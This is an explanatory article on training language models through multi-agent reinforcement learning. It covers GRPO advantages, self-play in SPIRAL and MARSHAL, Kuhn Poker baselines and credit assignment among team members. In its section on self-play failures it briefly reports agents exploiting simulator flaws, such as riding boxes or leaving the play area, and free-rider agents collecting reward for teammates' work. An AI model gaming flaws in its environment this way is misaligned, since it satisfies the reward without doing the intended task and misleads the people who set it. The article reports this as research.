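# Training AI systems on multi-agent teamwork and strategic decisions to improve reasoning

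## How training with other agents differs from training on single tasks

Multi-agent training is a form of reinforcement learning in which several agents act in the same task and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent is a running copy of a language model that works over many steps, with its own tools and context, meaning the text it can read at a given moment. The agents may be opponents in a game, members of a team or parties to a negotiation. Developers have usually trained reasoning models through single-task training, in which one agent attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task alone, a program checks the result, and the reward depends only on that result. Multi-agent training reuses most of the machinery of single-task training.

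### Reinforcement learning on one task

Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give the textbook form. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In a language model the policy sits in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). One round of training runs like this:

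1. The training program draws a prompt, for instance a competition problem with a known answer.
2. The model attempts the problem several times. Each complete attempt, with all its reasoning and tool use, is a rollout. Rollouts differ because the model samples its tokens at random from the policy's probabilities.
3. A checker gives each rollout a reward. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model on mathematics and code, a correct answer earned 1 and anything else 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Where no checker exists, developers often use a reward model, a separate model that learns from human preferences to give a single score, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.
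4. The program converts the rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a rollout did than some baseline.
5. An update to the weights makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantage more probable, and the tokens of rollouts with negative advantage less probable.

The baseline in step 4 can come from several places. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes it from the other rollouts on the same prompt. DeepSeek's supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives the formula:

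A_i = (R_i − mean R) / std R

R_i is the reward of rollout i, and std R is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a reward from the group's mean. Suppose only one of four rollouts succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. With two successes out of four, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

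If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. Conventions for calculating the standard deviation also differ. The arithmetic above divides by the number of rollouts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does; dividing by one fewer would give +1.5 and −0.5.

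In GRPO, every token in a rollout carries the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour on the way to a correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem, and only comparing many rollouts distinguishes the two. To stop one lucky attempt from changing the policy too much, the update compares each rollout's new probability with its old one and ignores gains beyond a set ratio. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO doesn't need that model, which helps even more when each attempt involves several agents.

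### What a second learning agent changes

Two agents are in a maze with two branches. The exit is equally likely to be at the end of either branch, and each agent has time to search only one. They are sure to find the exit if they take different branches, but find it only half the time if they take the same one. Both receive a reward of 1 if either gets out, and 0 otherwise. The five steps above still work, but the learning problem is now rather different.

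The answer to a mathematics problem stays the same throughout training, but an agent's best action can change when the other agents are also learning. If one agent in the maze goes left nine times in ten early in training, its partner earns 0.95 on average by going right and 0.55 by going left, so updates push the partner to the right. If the first agent's own updates then reduce how often it goes left to twice in ten, the partner earns 0.60 by going right and 0.90 by going left. The best action has changed even though the maze's rules have not. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) lists it among the central difficulties of the field, along with partial observation and credit assignment.

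Partial observation also occurs in single-task training, where an agent may not know what a file contains until it opens it. With several agents, some of the missing information is in other agents' contexts, and an agent has to ask for it or wait to be told. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four small language models that could read each other's messages but not each other's reasoning or tool results. In one task, each agent holds a private number and the team must return the full list in order, which no agent can do by reasoning alone. The researchers point out that the task gets harder as the team grows, because someone has to receive every other agent's number. If each transfer works 95% of the time, a given agent gets the whole list in about 86% of attempts in a team of four and about 46% in a team of sixteen.

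In multi-agent training, a message is an action for the agent that writes it and part of the environment for the agent that reads it. Jha and colleagues therefore apply the update only to the tokens an agent generated, and treat the messages it received as context.

Training with several agents also changes credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent or action deserves credit for a result. In single-task training, credit has to be spread over the steps of one rollout. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that with several agents, it has to be spread across agents as well as across time. The simplest approach is to give every member of a team the same credit. Jha and colleagues do this by using the GRPO formula to compare whole teams. Eight independent teams attempt the same problem, and every token from every member gets its team's advantage. In the four-rollout example,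 if each rollout were a team, every member of the successful team would get +1.73, including one that had walked in circles, while a careful searcher on a failed team would get −0.58. They defend this crude rule by arguing that behaviour common to good and bad teams cancels out in the comparison, leaving the behaviour that separates them.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) also gives one shared advantage to every token, in episodes that involve up to nine agents and can last over five hours. In both projects all agents run on the same weights, so each update changes every teammate at once. A separate literature covers whether finer ways of dividing the reward work better.

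The remaining difference is strategic. In the maze, neither left nor right is a good choice in itself, so an agent has to predict what its partner will do, ask its partner, or follow a convention that both have learned.

| | Single-task training | Multi-agent training |
|---|---|---|
| The reward depends on | the agent's own result | the actions of all agents in the episode |
| The environment | keeps the same rules throughout | shifts whenever the other agents learn |
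| Missing information sits in | files, tools, the outside world | those places and other agents' contexts |
| Credit has to spread over | the steps of one rollout | steps and agents |
| The best action | depends on the task | depends on the task and on what the others do |

### Zero-sum, cooperative and mixed-motive tasks

How much these differences matter depends on which agents' rewards conflict. Game theory distinguishes three cases, each shown in a payoff table below. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent that chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the agent that chooses the column.

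In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. For example, an attacker tries one of two doors while a guard watches one of them.

| | Guard watches door A | Guard watches door B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries door A | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Attacker tries door B | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

Any predictable preference is a weakness in this game, since a guard that notices the attacker favors door A will stand there. An attacker that picks each door half the time breaks even on average against every possible guard. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built programs that beat people at poker, said in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that self-play in two-player zero-sum games converges to a policy that no opponent can beat in expectation. In self-play, a model trains against or with copies of itself that improve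 as it improves. Brown added that in poker, the unbeatable policy wins less money from a weak player than a policy that exploits the player's mistakes.

In a fully cooperative task all agents receive the same reward. The maze is such a task:

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Agent goes right | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

An agent that chooses at random here guarantees itself 0.75 whatever its partner does, and no other policy guarantees more. But two agents with a working convention get 1 every time, so the cautious policy that was ideal against the guard does worse with a partner than a convention would. Brown made roughly this point when he warned that the defensive policy stops being useful outside two-player zero-sum games. He expected "really weird behavior" from the same kind of self-play in mathematics.

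Jha and colleagues use a larger maze in one experiment. Each junction has three doors leading deeper, so three levels of junctions lead to 27 end rooms, one of which has the exit. A complete search can take 780 moves, usually more than one agent can make within its token limit, so agents benefit from claiming branches and reporting which ones they have fully searched.

In mixed-motive games, which lie between these two, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two agents might be working on separate problems, each with a finding that would help the other. An agent gains 3 points from receiving a finding and loses 1 point by writing one up.

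| | Other agent shares | Other agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent stays silent | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

An agent earns one more point by staying silent, whatever the other agent does. But if both stay silent, they earn nothing, when they could have earned 2 points each. Economists call this a social dilemma. Jha and colleagues produced one in a control experiment where agents could still send messages but each was rewarded only for its own success, and these individual rewards undermined cooperation.

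If only the reward rule changes, so that each agent receives the sum of the two payoffs, sharing by both yields 4, sharing by one yields 2, and silence by both yields 0. Sharing is then always the better choice, so the dilemma disappears. A developer who picks a reward rule therefore also decides, perhaps unintentionally, which of the three games the model will practise. Outside the laboratory, the developer often has no such choice. A buyer and a seller both gain from a deal but still disagree about the price, and training cannot give them a shared reward when they act for different people.

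### Teams trained together and teams joined by prompts

Many systems called "multi-agent" involve no multi-agent training. A programmer takes a finished model, runs several copies, tells one to plan, one to write code and one to review, and connects them with a harness, the software that supplies tools and carries messages. The weights stay fixed, so all the teamwork comes from the instructions and the model's earlier training. Training a team means using the outcome of its joint work to update the weights. *Maestro* (2025) describes the shift to trained teams as a move from fixed prompts and wiring rules to collaboration that agents refine from experience.

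Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, falls between the two. Its developers trained only the orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and assigns parts of it to other agents, and froze the rest. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers said that when all the agents learned at once, it was unclear which ones deserved credit, and training became unstable.

Even a good harness may do little for a model that hasn't been trained to use it. Zarov and colleagues built a harness in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires specialists, and trained their 120-billion-parameter model, Avalon-M1-Mini, to work inside it. With eight specialists available, the model scored higher than it did as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points across all 16. The same harness lowered the scores of two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling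 Small, on 12 of the 16 benchmarks each.

This is suggestive, but team training is not the only difference between the two models. Nemotron 3 Super grew out of the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini, but the rest of its training was different. Comparing Avalon-M1-Mini before and after reinforcement learning avoids that problem. Its average score over the 16 benchmarks and four limits on team size rose from 46.3% to 51.8% after 200 updates. It is unclear how much of this gain came from better teamwork and how much from the agents becoming better at the work.

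Commercial products often leave it unclear whether their models were trained with other agents or only on single tasks. *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes an experimental feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which agents message each other and share a list of tasks. Such a feature can run on a model with or without team training, so it isn't evidence of how the model was trained.

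### Why developers train models together

Training agents with other agents is older than language models. In 2018 DeepMind trained a population of agents in parallel to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s AI agents are better than humans at being your teammate* reported that people who played alongside the agents rated them better teammates than most humans, but cautioned that the game's world was very simple. OpenAI's system for the five-against-five game Dota 2 and DeepMind's system for StarCraft II followed in 2018 and 2019, and both relied heavily on play against copies of themselves or earlier versions. OpenAI later found that simulated agents playing hide-and-seek against each other also invented tools and counter-tools. Each of these systems learned only one game and had no general use of language.

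Training with other agents is attractive for language models partly because it keeps supplying hard problems. A set of written questions runs out or becomes too easy, and a prompt that every rollout solves gives an advantage of zero. An opponent that learns stays difficult. In the Latent Space interview, Brown recalled that DeepMind's Go programs began with human games and then went far beyond human play through self-play. He thought it was tempting but wrong to expect language models to reach superintelligence the same way, for the reason the maze illustrates.

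A more practical reason to use several agents is to save time. Brown told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that models tend to do better when they reason for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Several agents can work on parts of a long task at once, though Brown conceded that this is less efficient than one agent with the whole problem in its context. Patel's example was OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, where 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Brown gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit for that result and gave most of it to the underlying model.

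The most ambitious motive is that working with others might make a model reason better in general. When OpenAI was recruiting for a multi-agent team in 2024, Brown wrote, "We view multi-agent as a path to even better AI reasoning", as quoted in The Decoder's *What comes after o1*. In the June 2025 interview, he argued that prehistoric people had the same anatomy as people today but built no semiconductors and put nobody on the moon. He attributed the difference to thousands of years in which billions of humans cooperated and competed. He said today's AIs are "kind of like the cavemen of AI", and that a civilisation of them could produce far more than any can now.

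A modern engineer outperforms a caveman largely because of knowledge that other people worked out and wrote down. This analogy supports letting many agents build on each other's findings. It gives weaker support to the idea that training in a team makes an agent reason better when it works alone. That idea is a claim about transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that were not part of the training, and it needs separate evidence.

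Others expected team training for more immediate reasons. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, a fictional company trains its model in March 2027 on research challenges with the instruction that "you and a thousand other copies must work together", and gives higher scores for more impressive progress. This is a cooperative task with one reward for the whole team, and it involves far more agents than the four in *s3* or the nine in *Avalon-M1*.

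Brown said in interviews in September 2026 that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. The newsletter Understanding AI reported his account in an article prompted by the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents took part. Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He attributed the improvement since then mainly to models becoming more general and more powerful. Understanding AI suspected that something else had also changed, and noted that he did not say what.

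## Self-play against an opponent that is also learning

Self-play is the simplest kind of multi-agent training to set up, because one model plays both sides. It also provides an opponent of the right strength, since a copy of the model is about as strong as the model itself, and the model keeps winning about half its games as both improve. The win rate matters because a model that always wins or always loses learns nothing, just as it learns nothing from a prompt that every rollout solves or every rollout fails. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the variance of the reward is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of games the model wins. The variance is 1 when the model wins half its games, 0.36 when it wins one in ten, and 0 when it wins none.

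Self-play works as a curriculum (a series of tasks that get harder as the learner improves) only if each side's discoveries give the other something new to learn. Otherwise, two equal players could repeat the same game forever.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI demonstrated such a curriculum in 2019 with simulated agents. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put up to three hiders and three seekers in an area with walls, ramps and boxes. Agents could drag the ramps and boxes around and lock them in place. Hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game. Nobody earned anything for touching a box or a ramp, but six strategies appeared in turn:

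1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together and locked them to make a shelter.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved ramps up to the shelter and jumped in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there.
5. By 380 million games in total, seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them.
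6. Hiders locked every box before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, a common way to encourage exploration. The exploring agents moved boxes much less when the state included every detail of the environment. Competition had led the hide-and-seek agents to the relevant objects without anyone having to specify them.

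The sequence depended on the training setup. Fewer strategies appeared when the rooms varied less, and agents trained with much smaller batches never reached the fourth. The rewards were also a poor guide to progress, because a player in a zero-sum game can improve and still receive less reward if its opponent improves faster. The hiders' reward continued to fall after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all.

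### SPIRAL: one language model in both seats

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, applied self-play to language models with three short games: TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. One model plays both sides, as follows:

1. The training program picks a game and sets up a starting position.
2. It gives the model a text description of the position and of the role it is playing. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move.
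3. The program carries out the move and prompts the same model in the other role. The two roles alternate until the game ends.
4. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. There are no rewards before the end.
5. The program subtracts a baseline from each reward to get an advantage, then updates the weights on the tokens from both sides.

The two sides share weights, so anything the model learns in one role also strengthens its next opponent. Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model for 400 updates with 128 samples each, which took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors.

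In Simple Negotiation, two players trade goods such as wheat and gold that are worth different amounts to each of them. A trade can leave both better off, which would normally make this a mixed-motive game. But SPIRAL rewards only winning, so the game becomes zero-sum, and a trade helps a player's score only if that player gains more from it than the opponent does.

The baseline in step 5 needs some care because the two roles may not be equally good. TicTacToe favors whoever moves first, for example. Liu and colleagues therefore use role-conditioned advantage estimation, which keeps a separate baseline for each game G and each role p:

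b(G,p) ← α·b(G,p) + (1 − α)·R_p

A(G,p) = R_p − b(G,p)

R_p is the reward that role p received in the latest game, and α is 0.95, so each baseline is a running average that gives 5% weight to the newest result. A player's advantage is positive when its reward is higher than the recent average for its role.

### Kuhn Poker and the worse seat

Kuhn Poker is small enough to show what such a baseline corrects. The deck has only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks, which adds nothing to the pot, or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

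*AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists the optimal strategies, where neither player can gain by deviating alone. After a check, the second player should always bet a King, never bet a Queen, and bet a Jack one time in three. The Jack can't win if the first player calls, so betting it is a bluff.

The rate of one in three comes from the choice facing a first player who has checked with a Queen and now faces a bet. The second player is equally likely to have a King or a Jack. If the second player bets every King and a share x of Jacks, a bet comes from a King with probability 1/(1 + x) and from a Jack with probability x/(1 + x). Calling loses two chips to a King and wins two from a Jack, so its average result is:

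(2x − 2) / (1 + x)

Folding always loses one chip. Calling and folding give equal results when 2x − 2 = −1 − x, which gives x = 1/3. The first player can exploit any other bluffing rate, by always folding the Queen if the second player bluffs less often than that and always calling if the second player bluffs more often.

The first player has more freedom and can bet a Jack at any rate from zero to one third, but must bet a King at three times that rate, so there is still one bluff for every three honest bets. Deception is therefore part of optimal play even in this tiny game, as *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) points out.

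Optimal play also leaves the first player at a disadvantage. The calculation is easiest for the optimal strategy in which the first player always checks at the start, calls a bet with every King and one Queen in three, and folds every Jack. The six possible deals are equally likely:

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
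| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18. The first player loses about 0.056 chips per hand and the second player wins the same amount.

If two perfect players train with a single baseline, that baseline is zero, the average return over both seats. The first player's moves then get an average advantage of −1/18 and the second player's get +1/18, even though neither player could do better by playing differently. With separate baselines of −1/18 for the first seat and +1/18 for the second, both average advantages are zero, as they should be.

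Over a very large number of hands, the error from a single baseline would cancel out. The probabilities of the available moves must add up to 1, so the same penalty on every move in a seat can't make all of them less probable. In a small batch, though, the penalty falls only on the moves the model happened to sample. Role baselines reduce this noise, and Liu and colleagues present theirs as a way to reduce variance.

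When both players play Kuhn Poker optimally, the correction from a seat baseline is tiny compared with the luck of the deal. The first player averages −1 chip with a Jack and +7/6 with a King, and the baseline removes none of that difference. The seats were much less equal in SPIRAL's training. Across its games, the first player won 42.7% of the time at the start and 62.4% after 400 updates. With rewards of +1 and −1, the first seat's average reward therefore rose from about −0.15 to +0.25. A running average can follow this reversal, but a correction fixed at its starting value would have ended up with the wrong sign.

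### Training without role baselines

Liu and colleagues also trained a model without role-conditioned advantages. Its written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until the model produced little more than the word "bet". They call this "thinking collapse", and say in one passage that it starts within 100 updates and in another that it starts after 200. The model's mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around update 150, and the size of its weight updates fluctuated widely before dropping to nearly zero. When the model was trained with role-conditioned advantages, its reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

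The comparison shows that some baseline is essential, but not that each role needs its own, because the formula for the version that collapsed uses raw rewards with no baseline. Another group ran a fairer test, comparing separate baselines with one shared baseline.

### MARSHAL: credit for each turn

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended self-play to cooperation by training on a small version of the card game Hanabi as well as TicTacToe and Kuhn Poker. In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about their cards, and both earn a point whenever either one plays a card in the right order. *MARSHAL* also changed GRPO, the method that compares rollouts in a group, in two ways.

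The first change gives each turn its own advantage. Suppose one player's three turns are a hint, a correctly played card and a pointless discard, and the rewards that follow them are 0, 1 and 0. Plain GRPO credits all three turns, including the discard, with the total reward of 1. MARSHAL credits each turn only with the rewards from that turn onward, so the hint gets 1 for the point it led to, the played card gets 1 and the discard gets 0. If the group's average is 0.5, the advantages are +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5.

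MARSHAL adds up the rewards before subtracting the average. An earlier version of GRPO for step-by-step rewards does the reverse, normalising each reward and then adding up those from the current turn onward. With that order, if the average reward per turn is 0.3, each scoreless turn counts as a loss of 0.3, and an early move in a long game accumulates more of these losses than the same move in a short one.

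The second change is to calculate that average separately for each player's role. SPIRAL's role baseline uses the same idea, but with a running average instead of an average over the current group of games.

Hanabi seems a natural case for the first change, because points arrive throughout the game and a hint pays off only later. It has less need of the second, since both players receive the same points. To test SPIRAL's method on cooperation, Yuan and colleagues used it to train a model on their own three games. They also trained a model with their method on the two competitive games alone. The scores below run from 0, the worst result they observed, to 100, the theoretical best:

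| Training | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | Leduc Hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARSHAL's method, all three games | 54.3 | 36.8 | 54.6 |
| SPIRAL's method, same three games | 24.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| MARSHAL's method, competitive games only | 24.5 | 11.5 | 30.0 |

Simple Hanabi and Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, were not part of the training. Yuan and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs credit for each turn, but their other results are less clear. For a model trained only on Mini Hanabi, removing the turn-level advantages lowered its score in that game only slightly, from 55.6 to 53.2, and removing the separate roles lowered it to 52.5. A model trained only on TicTacToe scored 50.5 on Mini Hanabi with turn-level advantages and 34.8 without them. So turn-level credit probably matters most when a model has to learn several games at once, or when it moves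 to a new game.

Keeping a separate average for each role mattered more in poker, at least for transfer. When Yuan and colleagues used one average for both roles, the model trained on Kuhn Poker scored 35.7 in the first seat and 21.5 in the second at Leduc Hold'em, compared with 63.9 and 62.1 when each role had its own. But its Kuhn Poker scores fell by only about three points in each seat.

The four-billion-parameter model's largest gain in an unfamiliar game was 28.7 points, on Leduc Hold'em. Yuan and colleagues give the same number in their ICLR 2026 abstract, where they call it a percentage improvement, but 28.1 in their slides. Both figures are points on the scale above. On Simple Hanabi, the model's score more than doubled, from about 14 to about 37, a gain of 22.9 points. An eight-billion-parameter model improved even more on Leduc Hold'em, from 7.3 to 53.9. In the Hanabi tests, the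 partner is another copy of the model, so a good score may partly reflect conventions that people don't share.

### How self-play fails

**Cycles.** A model can keep finding better replies to its current opponent without getting any better overall. Kuhn Poker shows how this might happen. Suppose the first player always checks at the start and the second player never bluffs:

1. The first player learns to fold the Queen to a bet, which loses one chip where calling would lose two.
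2. The second player learns to bluff with every Jack, because this now loses half a chip on average and checking loses a whole one.
3. The first player learns to call with the Queen, which now breaks even.
4. The second player learns to stop bluffing, because a bluff now loses two chips.

Both players are back where they started, although every change was an improvement when they made it. This can happen even though, as Brown points out, self-play converges in such games, because the usual proofs concern the average of a player's policies over the whole of training. The latest policy can keep cycling, which is one reason to keep old versions of a model as opponents.

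Win rates in self-play can't reveal a cycle. Liu and colleagues found that their model won 52.3% of games against its version from 16 updates earlier at update 16, 51.7% at update 128 and 50.9% at update 384. This shows that the opponent kept up, but a model going in circles could produce the same figures. Results against an outside opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, are better evidence:

| Player | TicTacToe wins | Kuhn Poker wins | Simple Negotiation wins |
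|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% |
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% |
| Base model after self-play | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% |

The model improved, but probably in part by learning to follow the rules. The base model did worse than random play in two of the games. At the start, its self-play games lasted 1.69 moves on average, while a win in TicTacToe takes at least five. After self-play, the model was about as good as an instruction-tuned model in TicTacToe, somewhat better in poker and clearly worse in negotiation.

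**Exploiting a fixed opponent.** Fixing the opponent prevents cycles, but the model may learn tricks that work only against that opponent. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on TicTacToe against a fixed search program. It scored higher than the self-play model at TicTacToe (88.0 vs. 75.3 when moving first) but lower at Connect Four (20.4 vs. 30.7).

Training against an optimal Kuhn Poker player hurt the model even more, and it then lost every test game of TicTacToe and scored zero in Hanabi. It had probably stopped producing valid moves, since a badly formatted answer lost the game at once and the untrained model had often won these TicTacToe games. A model also learns little about some decisions from an optimal opponent. Against a player who bluffs with a Jack one time in three, calling and folding with a Queen both lose one chip on average, so the model can't learn from the rewards how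 often to do each.

Liu and colleagues had similar trouble with fixed opponents. A model that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won none of its games at update 16 and 62.5% at update 384. They interpret this as the model exploiting its opponent, though real learning would also raise the win rate. Their better evidence for exploitation is that gains on other tasks levelled off. Training against opponents that moved at random collapsed completely. According to the project page for *SPIRAL*, this happened because earning any reward required valid moves through a whole game, which becomes exponentially less likely as games get longer.

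Models can also reason too much, which is the opposite of thinking collapse. When Yuan and colleagues removed their reward for short answers, the average answer grew from 1,700 to 1,954 tokens, and the share of Mini Hanabi games lost because of overlong answers rose from 9.6% to 20.4%.

Agents under competitive pressure also find flaws in the game's software. The box-riding seekers exploited a quirk of the simulator, and some hiders left the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. Liu and colleagues saw no significant cases of this in their simpler games, but warn that it could happen in complex ones.

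Some games are too small for self-play to keep improving a model. Perfect play in TicTacToe always ends in a draw, so two perfect copies of a model would get zero reward every game and learn nothing more. Kuhn Poker has only twelve situations in which a player must decide, one for each combination of three cards and four betting histories. Baker and colleagues doubted that even hide-and-seek, with its boxes and ramps, would produce a seventh strategy without changes to the environment.

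Liu and colleagues report that their gains levelled off in long training runs, and they list the simplicity of their games as a limitation. But models can stop improving well before they master a game. After 200 updates, MARSHAL's model lost an average of 0.114 chips per hand to an optimal Kuhn Poker player from the first seat and 0.141 from the second, compared with 0.148 and 0.141 before training. A perfect player would lose 0.056 from the first seat and win 0.056 from the second. Over 1,000 hands, luck alone shifts such an average by about 0.04 chips, so these figures show no clear gain, even though the model had trained on this game.

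Larger versions of the same games can supply harder problems. SPIRAL's model won 27.3% of its games against Gemini on a five-by-five TicTacToe board it had never trained on, about half its rate on the ordinary board. In Kuhn Poker with five cards, it won 50.1%, slightly less than with three. Yuan and colleagues propose going further, to simulated software projects and collaborative research, where more than two agents would have to work together.

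## Dividing a team's reward among its members

A team has only one result, so the developer has to choose how much of it to credit to each member. This choice doesn't arise in a two-player zero-sum game, where each player has its own reward.

Suppose three agents answer a research question. The searcher looks for a document that contains the answer, the checker looks for an error in the draft, and the assistant either runs extra searches or does nothing. The team succeeds only if the searcher finds the document and the checker catches the error. The assistant's searches happen to make no difference. Four rollouts go as follows:

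| Rollout | Searcher | Checker | Assistant | Team return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds the document | catches the error | does nothing | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | misses the document | catches the error | searches | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | finds the document | misses the error | does nothing | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | finds the document | catches the error | searches | 1 | +1 |

Two of the four rollouts succeed, so winning teams get an advantage of +1 and losing teams get −1. If every member receives its team's advantage, the assistant in rollout 1 is a free-rider, an agent that collects reward for its teammates' work. Training reinforces its idleness as strongly as the work that produced the answer. In rollout 3, training penalises the searcher for doing its job.

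The errors in single rollouts cancel out in the totals over all four, which is the effect Jha and colleagues rely on. Finding the document gets +1 − 1 + 1 = +1, and so does catching the error. Missing either gets −1. Doing nothing gets +1 − 1 = 0, and so does searching.

Four rollouts are too few to rely on this. If the assistant had also searched in rollout 3, the totals would have been +1 for doing nothing and −1 for searching, and the update would have taught it to do nothing.

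The number of rollouts needed depends on how much the agent affects the team's success rate. Suppose the assistant's searches raise that rate by d, from just under one half to just over. If the assistant searches in half of n rollouts, the measured difference in success rate between the two halves has a standard error of about 1/√n. For d to be twice that error, n has to be about 4/d². An agent that changes the success rate by 40 percentage points needs 25 rollouts, and one that changes it by 10 points needs 400.

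Averaging also works only if an assistant's behaviour varies between rollouts. If an assistant does nothing in all four, its advantages add up to zero, so training neither reinforces nor corrects its idleness.

### Estimating each agent's contribution

Before language models, researchers mostly tried to calculate what each agent had added. Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward, from 2001, compares the team's return G with the return it would have had if agent i had taken some default action instead:

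D_i = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by the default)

If the default is to do nothing, the team in rollout 1 would have failed without the searcher or without the checker, so each gets 1 − 0 = 1. It would have succeeded without the assistant, which gets 1 − 1 = 0. In rollout 3, everyone gets 0 because the team still fails whichever member is removed. The searcher is not penalized, but it gets no credit for finding the document.

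This requires an extra run for every agent in each rollout, so a group of 16 rollouts with nine agents each would need 144 replays. Replays with language models are random, so one replay per agent in each rollout may not be enough.

Foerster and colleagues' counterfactual baseline, from 2018, replaces the replays with a critic, a second model that predicts the team's return Q for any combination of actions in situation s:

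A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′) · Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a′)

The sum runs over every action a′ that agent i could have taken, with each term weighted by the probability π_i(a′) that its policy would take that action. If the checker catches the error half the time, its baseline in rollout 1 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Catching the error has an advantage of +0.5, and missing it in rollout 3 has an advantage of −0.5. The assistant's advantage is correctly zero in every rollout.

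This works well when an agent chooses among a few moves. A language model's action may be a message of several hundred tokens, which has too many possible alternatives to list. The critic also has to learn each agent's contribution from the same noisy team returns, so part of the problem of dividing the reward shifts to training the critic.

Value factorisation learns a separate value for each agent and requires the values to combine into the team's. In the simplest version, which Sunehag and colleagues proposed in 2018, they add up:

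Q_team = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

Each agent can then choose its own highest-valued action, and the team's total will also be as high as possible. But some tasks can't be split this way. In the two-branch maze, the team's expected reward is 1 if the two agents take different branches and 0.5 if they take the same one. The two cases with different branches require Q_1(left) + Q_2(right) = 1 and Q_1(right) + Q_2(left) = 1, so the four values must add up to 2. The two cases with the same branch require those four values to add up to 1, so no set of values fits all four cases.

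QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced the same year, allows any combination in which the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises:

∂Q_team / ∂Q_i ≥ 0

This doesn't solve the problem in the maze, because whether left is better than right for one agent depends on where the other goes. Both methods can work there if the agents talk first, since an agent's value for "left" can then depend on a message that its partner is going right.

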